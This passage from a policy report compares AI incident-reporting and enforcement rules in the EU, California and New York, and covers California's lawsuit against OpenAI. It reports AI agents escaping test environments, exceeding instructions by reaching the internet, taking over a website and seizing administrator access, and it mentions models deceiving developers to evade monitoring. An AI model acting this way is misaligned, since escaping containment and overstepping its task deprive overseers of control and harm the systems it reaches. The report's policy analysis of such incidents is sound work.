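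Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters* had described the rule as resting mainly on the order and the Defense Production Act. The revocation removed the order but left the Act in place. The department had never made the rule final, so it bound nobody and did not need to be repealed. No court had ruled on whether the Act could support a permanent duty of this kind, so a later administration that tried again would face the same legal doubt.

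### From results to harm

The later laws require reports of events, and most of the events involve harm.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

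- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These cover far more kinds of harm than the American laws, and a single death is enough. But the harm must have happened.

The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice gives its signatories deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The five-day category is the only one that does not depend on injury or damage, and it includes a model's weights leaving the company, whether they are stolen or the model copies itself out. Reports must also include data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident,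 but signatories need not report a near miss on its own.

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025): harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The condition that theft must lead to death or injury is hard to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to the state until somebody was hurt. The revoked order called for companies to report how they protected their weights.

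Frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a frightening test result alone does not trigger it, even if the danger is urgent.

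Earlier versions of SB 53 would have sent the reports to the Attorney General, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In a later analysis, the reports go to the emergency office instead. A company may write more freely to an office that responds to emergencies than to one that could sue it, although the final law lets both offices pass reports on.

New York's original RAISE Act had a broader definition of "safety incident" than California's, requiring only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had to notify the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so they could not wait for certainty. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's definition, and the reports now go to the new office in the Department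 of Financial Services. New York will therefore hear about the same narrow set of events sooner than California.

| Text | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training plans, protection of weights, red-team results | Ongoing; quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce Department | Companies could request confidential treatment |
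| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Cal OES; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Exempt from public-records requests |
| RAISE Act, final version | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely modelled on California's rules |

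### Who gets to read a report

SB 53 allows the Attorney General and Cal OES to forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report may not reveal trade secrets.

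Other developers are missing from this list, although Shevlane and colleagues listed them first among the recipients. If one company finds that a training method makes models deceptive, SB 53 provides no way for it to warn a competitor that is about to use the same method. An anonymised summary months later would be a poor substitute. Few companies train such models, and a summary specific enough to be useful might well reveal which company it came from.

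Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* directs both developers and members of the public to a confidential online portal for reporting incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Public reports could matter when the victim notices an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but a victim may not know that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was.

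SB 53 also allows for a federal reporting duty, though none exists yet. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated standard then meets California's requirement by complying with it, and violates California law if it does not.

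### Mythos leaves its test environment

In spring 2026, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated computer system and send a message back. It did so and then, KQED reports, built a multi-step process to reach the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do. This section assumes that Mythos is large enough for all of these laws to cover it.

Shevlane and colleagues would count this as a clear incident. The evaluation found a dangerous ability, and the model's extra step suggests that it tends to exceed its instructions. Under Executive Order 14110, Anthropic would have had to report the result as part of its red-team findings on software exploits, even if the test had gone as planned.

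The escape would not be a serious incident under Article 55, because it caused none of the four harms. The Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches might have applied if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, but it only sent a message and gained a route to the internet. The AI Office could expect to learn of the result from the Model Report when the model went on the EU market.

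The developer would not have to report the test to California either. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply because the test injured nobody. The fourth requires the model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and KQED's account describes a model that did more than it was told, with no sign that it hid anything. The test would therefore fall outside the definition even without the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. New York's final law leads to the same result, so its 72-hour reporting period would not start.

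One reporting category in the original RAISE Act was a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that gave evidence of increased risk. The escape was requested but the route to the internet was not, so a careful lawyer would probably have advised Anthropic to report the route.

Governments are even less likely to learn quickly about a dangerous ability that has not led to an incident. If a study found that Mythos helped novices plan a biological attack, the finding would not meet any incident definition in force, because the model would only have answered questions.

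### What the definitions have missed

California lawmakers knew that SB 53 set high reporting thresholds. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met them when the law passed, according to Mission Local. The site also reported that the law did not cover the breaches that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

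The best evidence of the gap is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's report, published by KPBS as *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure is one side's account of an admission, and some of the cases may have been trivial. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so the state learned the number from an investigation that followed a famous attack, not from its reporting system.

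OpenAI had also admitted, after the Hugging Face attack, that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Such gaps weaken every reporting deadline that runs from discovery, because a company that does not watch its models closely may never discover incidents that a more watchful company would have to report within days.

The case for a narrow definition is that a small state office could not handle every odd result from companies that run thousands of tests, and that serious reports might get lost among trivial ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, treats how to sort incident information as one of the design choices that will shape the law for years. Its writers include Marta Ziosi, who helped lead the drafting of the EU Code's evaluation rules, and Michael Chen, who has since joined Cal OES. The report concludes that California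 will have to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

On 18 November, California published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement does not specify which events would be added, and only the legislature can amend the statute that defines a reportable incident.

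SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With few new procedures, the legislature could also require a confidential report whenever a model crosses one of these thresholds or leaves its test environment without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would restore much of what Shevlane and colleagues meant by an incident without sending the office routine results. However, companies choose the thresholds, and the requirement would give them another reason to set them high. The rule on escapes would not have that problem, because whether a model got out does not depend on a threshold the company sets.

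## Enforcement, challenges and compliance so far

A duty to test, report or publish has little effect unless an authority can identify and penalise companies that ignore it. The European Commission gained that power over general-purpose models in August 2026 and has started questioning companies. California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, but he based his case against OpenAI on older laws. New York's authorities can begin enforcement on 1 January 2027.

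### Who enforces each law

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Providers have had to evaluate their most capable models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those that didn't until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92) and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

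According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, an information request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider must supply, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services enforces the filing rules. A large developer that fails to keep its disclosure statement current, or to pay its share of the office's costs, can owe $1,000 a day on top of the unpaid sum. Private parties cannot sue under the RAISE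 Act.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests in August and November; no known fine |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force; no known penalty |
| RAISE Act, final version | New York's Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for filings and fees | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for filings and fees | Registration open; law not yet in force |

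The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue, while the American maximums are fixed. If the maker of Birch, the larger of the two invented models, had annual revenue of $600 million, the Commission could fine it up to about $18 million. At $60 billion the limit would be $1.8 billion, while California's would still be $1 million per violation. A company that broke several promises might face several penalties, but for the largest developers even ten $1 million penalties would cost less than a short delay to a launch.

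New York's RAISE Act would still require Birch's maker to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours if it earned only $200 million. But Davis Polk describes liability under the act as falling on large developers, so smaller ones appear to face no fine for breaching their duties.

### When New York developers must register

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its online registration portal on 10 November and that large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, to register. They must renew their registration statement every two years, or sooner if something material in it changes, such as the company's ownership. A September report by the local radio station WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), said that developers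 would have to register "come November", but that was when registration opened.

New York has also been hiring. Its Department of Financial Services houses the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This expertise could matter more than the size of the fines, because officials who cannot judge a test will not notice when a framework describes a weak one. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would proceed against a company that does not register.

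### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, less than a month after its powers began. One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. The other covered how providers protect their models, use independent external evaluators, and monitor models once they are on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but by October OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among them, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported.

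The question about external evaluators is the closest to the 2023 proposals, and it may go beyond what the Act requires. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But only the Code of Practice requires outside testers, and only for companies that signed it. If the AI Office holds every provider to Virkkunen's reading, they will all have to meet the Code's standard in practice, though a company that has not signed could challenge that in court.

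On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Fines for late reporting cannot solve that problem, so the Commission would have to enforce the duty to monitor.

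The Commission's public statements have been more forceful than its known actions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Its known steps so far are requests for information, which Virkkunen said are always the first stage and could be followed by investigations. Four months is a short time for a regulator to collect evidence that will survive a court challenge, so the absence of a fine is not yet strong evidence of whether the Commission is willing to impose one.

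### California's case against OpenAI

California moved faster, though not under its frontier law. After the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, and around the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In August, a coalition of 15 states had also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta sued on 16 November.

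The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It describes further attacks, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. It also accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking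 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

SB 53 seems to have been written for companies that break their own safety policies. California has not explained why it relied on other laws instead, but there are at least two likely reasons.

SB 53's duty to comply covers only a developer's published framework, which may not include an internal policy on monitoring test environments. Its ban on false statements is also narrower than the Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading business statements in general.

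The older laws also offer remedies that suit the problem better. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the more than 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be a little over $400,000. The number of violations could be much larger, depending on how the court counts misleading statements. Even so, an order on how OpenAI must contain and monitor its models would matter more than the money.

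A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

### Did the laws change how companies test?

Dangerous capability evaluations, such as the early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, are older than any of these laws, and so are frontier AI frameworks. A framework or table of test results published in 2026 is therefore not evidence by itself that the law changed anything.

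A fair comparison would use the same company's documents from before and after its legal duties began. It would count the tests the company added or dropped, check whether its promises became more specific or vaguer, and look for developers that published nothing until they had to. For Europe, it would also need the Model Reports, which the AI Office receives in full but the public does not.

The OpenAI case instead concerns whether a company's conduct matches its documents. If the state proves its allegations, OpenAI described controls that it did not apply, and its published documents would not have revealed this. The evidence came from a victim, outside investigators and subpoenas. One case that began with a highly visible failure cannot establish how common such gaps are, although Virkkunen said the Commission knew of incidents at other companies.

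### The federal effort to override state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, about a week before Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but an AI Litigation Task Force in the Department of Justice has the job of suing over such laws, and federal agencies may try to withhold money from states.

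Davis Wright Tremaine identified three arguments that the federal government might use, and they apply unevenly to laws on frontier models.

- *State laws force models to give false answers.* This concerns rules against bias and differential treatment. It has almost no bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate what a model tells its users about people.
- *Disclosure is compelled speech.* The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, so this argument fits laws that require companies to publish documents. It is weaker against the final texts than against a law with a state-approved safety doctrine, because each developer writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds.
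- *A patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce.* New York's decision to copy most of California's text weakens this objection. The remaining differences, such as 72 hours against 15 days for incident reports and Illinois's audits, add costs, but a company can meet all of them at once by following the strictest.

Lawmakers chose a duty to publish partly because it was lighter than a duty to test, but requiring a developer to explain its views on risk publicly raises more First Amendment questions than requiring it to run a test. Courts are generally more tolerant of required statements of fact in commerce than of required opinions, and a framework contains both.

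No court is known to have struck down either law because of the order. SB 53 remains in force, and New York is registering developers.

Only Congress could override the state laws all at once, and the November 2026 elections made that less likely. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Trahan's planned version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. State attorneys general of both parties, including Bonta, have asked Congress to regulate the largest models, so the dispute is mostly over whether a federal law should set a minimum or a maximum for state rules.

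"Less strict" would be hard to apply where each law is stricter on a different point. If a federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident but counted every escape from a test environment as one, New York's law would have a stricter deadline, 72 hours, but a narrower definition of an incident. A court would have to compare the laws provision by provision, or a company might have to follow New York's deadline for some events and the federal one for others.

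Democrats cannot pass their version alone either. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So in 2027 the state laws will most likely stay in place and more states will pass their own. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and took over the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

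### Enforceable promises, or existing practice written into law?

In an AEI report, John Bailey defends disclosure laws, arguing that they hold developers to their safety commitments. In his view, the voluntary frameworks of 2023 to 2025 were only promises, which a company could drop when a competitor pulled ahead. Now a large developer must have a framework and follow it, and in California it risks a penalty if it doesn't.

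California is suing OpenAI over broken assurances under laws that existed long before SB 53, so a company's safety promises already had some legal force. SB 53 adds to that force in three ways. A developer can no longer avoid liability by promising nothing, since it must publish a framework. The state can penalise a broken commitment without having to show that the company misled anyone. The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million, 400 times the $2,500 that California is seeking from each OpenAI company.

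The less favourable reading is that these laws only made the leading companies' existing practices a legal duty. California and New York both leave the choice of tests to the developer, which supports this reading. The enforcement record so far does not contradict it, since no authority is known to have penalised a developer for testing too little.

The two readings are compatible, because a law can make a promise binding without improving it, but they lead to different predictions. If Bailey is right, companies will keep their commitments specific. If the critics are right, the frameworks will become vaguer once the first penalty shows companies the risk of making precise promises. The annual reviews due in 2027 will give the first good evidence. For now the critics have the better case on testing itself, because the two pressures that could improve it, the Code's rules and the AI Office's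 questions about outside evaluators, both come from Europe.
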